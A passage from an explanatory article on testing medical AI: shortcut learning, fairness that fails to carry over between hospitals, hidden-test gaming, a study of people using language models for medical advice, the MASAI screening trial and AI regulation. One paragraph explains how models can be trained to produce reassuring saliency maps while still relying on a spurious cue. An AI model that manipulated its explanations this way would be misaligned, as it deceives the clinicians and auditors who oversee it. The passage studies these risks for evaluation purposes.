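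The case for approving the model only for trauma patients depends on why it does so well on them. Suppose these patients wear neck collars that are visible on the scans, and editing out the collars lowers the model's sensitivity from 97% to 60%. If the hospital later stopped using collars routinely, the model might miss 360 bleeds in trauma patients instead of 27. The harm would be 360 + 200 = 560 units, nearly twice that of current practice. The hospital could still approve the model for trauma patients, on condition that it retests the model before changing how it uses collars.

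### When the supplements become targets

Suppose the hospital adds a rule that a model must find at least 80% of the bleeds in walk-in patients. Developers who respond by collecting more scans from such patients may well improve their models, but a model could also pass by luck. One that finds 70% of these bleeds on average has a 1.6% chance of finding at least 80 in a test with 100. If developers try 20 equally good versions whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 28%.

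They might also lower the threshold for walk-in patients alone. This would detect more bleeds but cause more false alarms, which might be an acceptable tradeoff. But it would not make the model safer for an at-risk patient group missing from the hospital's list.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether good results for patient subgroups at one hospital carry over to others. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using six training methods, some designed to make models fairer. They compared the share of ill patients whom each model wrongly cleared in two groups, such as the youngest and oldest adults, and used the gap as their measure of unfairness.

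Models trained in the ordinary way had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Models that encoded more information about patients' age, race or sex tended to have larger gaps, which is consistent with the models using these attributes as shortcuts. The fairness methods could close gaps at the Boston hospital with little loss of AUC.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five outside collections. A model's overall AUC in Boston was a good guide to its AUC elsewhere, but its fairness in Boston was not a good guide to its fairness elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three others, the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation was 0.98 for fairness across ages in diagnosing fluid around the lungs, but −0.50 for fairness between white men and Black women in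 diagnosing collapsed lungs.

A developer who picked the model with the smallest gap in Boston would therefore often have picked the wrong one for another hospital. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing a model using only the Boston data. On average, choosing the model whose internal numbers carried the least information about the patients' group led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. The 42 settings in the comparison all came from the same five collections, so their results are not independent.

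This result also suggests that a measure can stay useful after it becomes a training target. One of the six methods trains a model to make the patient's group hard for a second network to predict, so this measure of reliance is itself the target. That method gave the smallest average gap of the six at the outside hospitals.

Fairness training can have other drawbacks, however. Among models trained to recognise X-rays with no abnormality, those with smaller gaps between patient groups in missed illness tended to have larger gaps in how well their probabilities matched the true risks. Yang and colleagues also note that a model should not ignore an attribute that directly affects the disease, as sex does in breast cancer.

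A similar study suggests that a diagnostic score is not enough to judge whether training has removed a shortcut. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several methods of separating signs of disease from other information. The models' internal numbers showed differences between the methods that did not appear in the classification scores. The best models combined one of these methods with rebalanced training data.

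Saliency maps are easier to game, because developers can train directly for a reassuring picture. They add a second term to the training penalty:

diagnostic error + λ × difference from the desired map

A model can be trained to control how its explanation maps look as well as to give accurate answers. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) did this with networks that recognise everyday objects, and radically changed the maps from several methods, including Grad-CAM, with little loss of accuracy. A developer could do the same to a diagnostic model, so that its maps highlighted the lungs while it continued to use a hospital's marker. A team that kept whichever model had the most convincing maps would also be selecting for the maps' appearance, even without intending to.

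One safeguard is to hide the test cases so that developers can't tune a model to them, but repeated attempts weaken this protection. If developers can submit 20 versions and learn each time whether the model passed, the 28% chance from the earlier example applies again. A hidden test therefore needs a limit on attempts or new cases for each attempt, and it should also be external.

Evaluators could also change which slices of the test data they use in each evaluation. Suppose doctors list 50 slices, a model fails on five of them, and the evaluator draws ten at random. The draw will include at least one of the five about 69% of the time. Developers who don't know which ten to expect have a reason to check all 50.

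Outside auditors could run these tests and edit images to check whether the model relies on a cue. They would need access to the model and to patients' data, and an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may hesitate to report a failure. Outside checks are still needed. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, did not require external validation and relied on the developer's own assessment. Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, advises hospitals to test any outside model on their own patients, as Trafton reports in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

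### Choosing candidates and justifying use

In a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, Zhang, Hyewon Jeong and colleagues argue that benchmarks should be used only to select candidate models, not to justify using them on patients. They point out that many systems with strong results on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have brought clinical benefits. They call for more prospective studies, which follow patients from the time the model is used.

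Their paper says that benchmarks "often tell us very little" about readiness. Another version of its abstract makes the stronger claim that benchmarks "fundamentally cannot establish" it. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because a bad enough result on a relevant benchmark is a good reason to reject a model.

Alaa and colleagues, who checked an exam benchmark against real patients, are more hopeful about improving the tests. Gu and colleagues recommend using benchmarks to diagnose particular weaknesses and scoring different abilities separately. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* cites a review in which only 5% of studies evaluating language models for health care used real patient data.

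*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) suggests how far improved benchmarks could support a claim of safety. In the experiment, 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios, then tried to name the conditions that might be responsible and decide what care was needed. Some used one of three language models from 2024, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches.

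Working alone from the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people using the models. On the choice of care, the models alone scored 56.3%, while their users scored less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

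*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) divides the drop of about 61 points into steps.

| What the researchers tested | Relevant condition named | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Model given the doctors' full description | 95% | |
| Model given a user's description in one message | 83% | 12 points |
| Model in a conversation with a user | 64% | 19 points |
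| User's own answer after the conversation | 34% | 30 points |

A benchmark that used real conversations could capture the first two drops, which total 31 points, but measuring the third requires observing what people do with the advice. Raman and colleagues caution that the size of each drop depends on their order, and that the figures may not apply elsewhere.

This failure came from the interaction between users and models, not from a shortcut. The models could identify the conditions from a full description, and they could not have memorised the scenarios because doctors had written them for the study. But users often left out important facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but a model told one to seek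 emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Users also had trouble recognising good advice. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 39%.

Bean and colleagues tried a cheaper test in which another language model played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their scores on the different scenarios were unrelated to people's scores, so the simulation could not predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

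The participants were paid a small amount to act out a scenario, whereas someone with a real illness might try harder or be too frightened to describe it well. Newer models may also ask better questions. Even so, the model's score alone is not a safe guide to how well people will do when they use it.

A trial can also measure the wrong outcome. Raman and colleagues describe a study of health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. The workers preferred the notes they wrote with a language model's help, but they did not become better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

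### A trial that followed patients

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast screening by randomly assigning 105,934 women to one of two groups and following them after their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read it, and also helped them find suspicious areas.

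The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that are not detected at screening but are diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. A system that scored well by using a spurious cue but missed dangerous cancers would probably raise this rate. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

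| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The upper limit of 1.18 just meets that condition. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

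The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, and that there were about 82 interval cancers (those that appear between screenings) with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI thus found about 80 more cancers, but reduced interval cancers by only about 11. Some of the rest would probably have been found at the next screening, and earlier treatment might help those women. Others might never have caused harm. The interval cancer results can't show how many cancers were of each kind, or whether AI saves lives.

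Even so, this is much stronger evidence than a score on stored mammograms, because it covers the combined work of the radiologists and the AI and includes cancers that both missed. The gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. It held for invasive cancers but not for cancers that had yet to spread into surrounding tissue.

The result applies to one AI system, used in a particular way in Swedish screening. The last women joined in December 2022, and the interval cancer results came out in early 2026. Developers can release several new versions in that time, so hospitals will often have to decide whether evidence about an old version applies to the new one.

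### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. Its cover labels the recommendations nonbinding and the draft not for implementation. According to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, the draft recommends that developers plan their subgroup analyses in advance and test performance on data from sites that supplied no training data. Planning the analyses in advance makes it harder to report only the subgroups with good results.

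The draft was still not final in October 2026, but Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it was among the FDA's top priorities for the next 12 months. The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, which writes text or makes images. In August 2026, it asked for public comments on how to evaluate such devices before they reach the market and monitor them afterwards.

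The EU's AI Act classes many AI medical devices as high-risk. Article 10 requires the data used to test high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom they will be used, and to take account of the setting. It does not specifically require a test at a hospital that supplied no training data. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review.

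STARD-AI, a reporting guideline published in 2025, covers studies of how accurately AI diagnoses disease. Researchers who follow it describe their datasets, the AI system and how they tested it, and address bias and fairness. This helps readers judge whether a test was external and which patients it covered. But a model can be unsafe even if the study of it follows the guideline fully.

MedTech Dive reports that the FDA draft also recommends a plan for monitoring a device after release, because changes in patients or disease patterns can affect its performance. Such a plan has to include patients whom the model clears. In the head-scan example, a hospital that checked only flagged scans would find 450 false alarms and none of the 87 missed bleeds.

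Following up a random sample of cleared patients would help, but the choice of sample matters. In a sample of 200 drawn from all cleared patients, the hospital could expect to find about two missed bleeds, which might not cause concern. In a sample of 200 cleared walk-in patients, it could expect about six. Monitoring would therefore be more likely to reveal the problem if the hospital had already identified walk-in patients as a group to watch.
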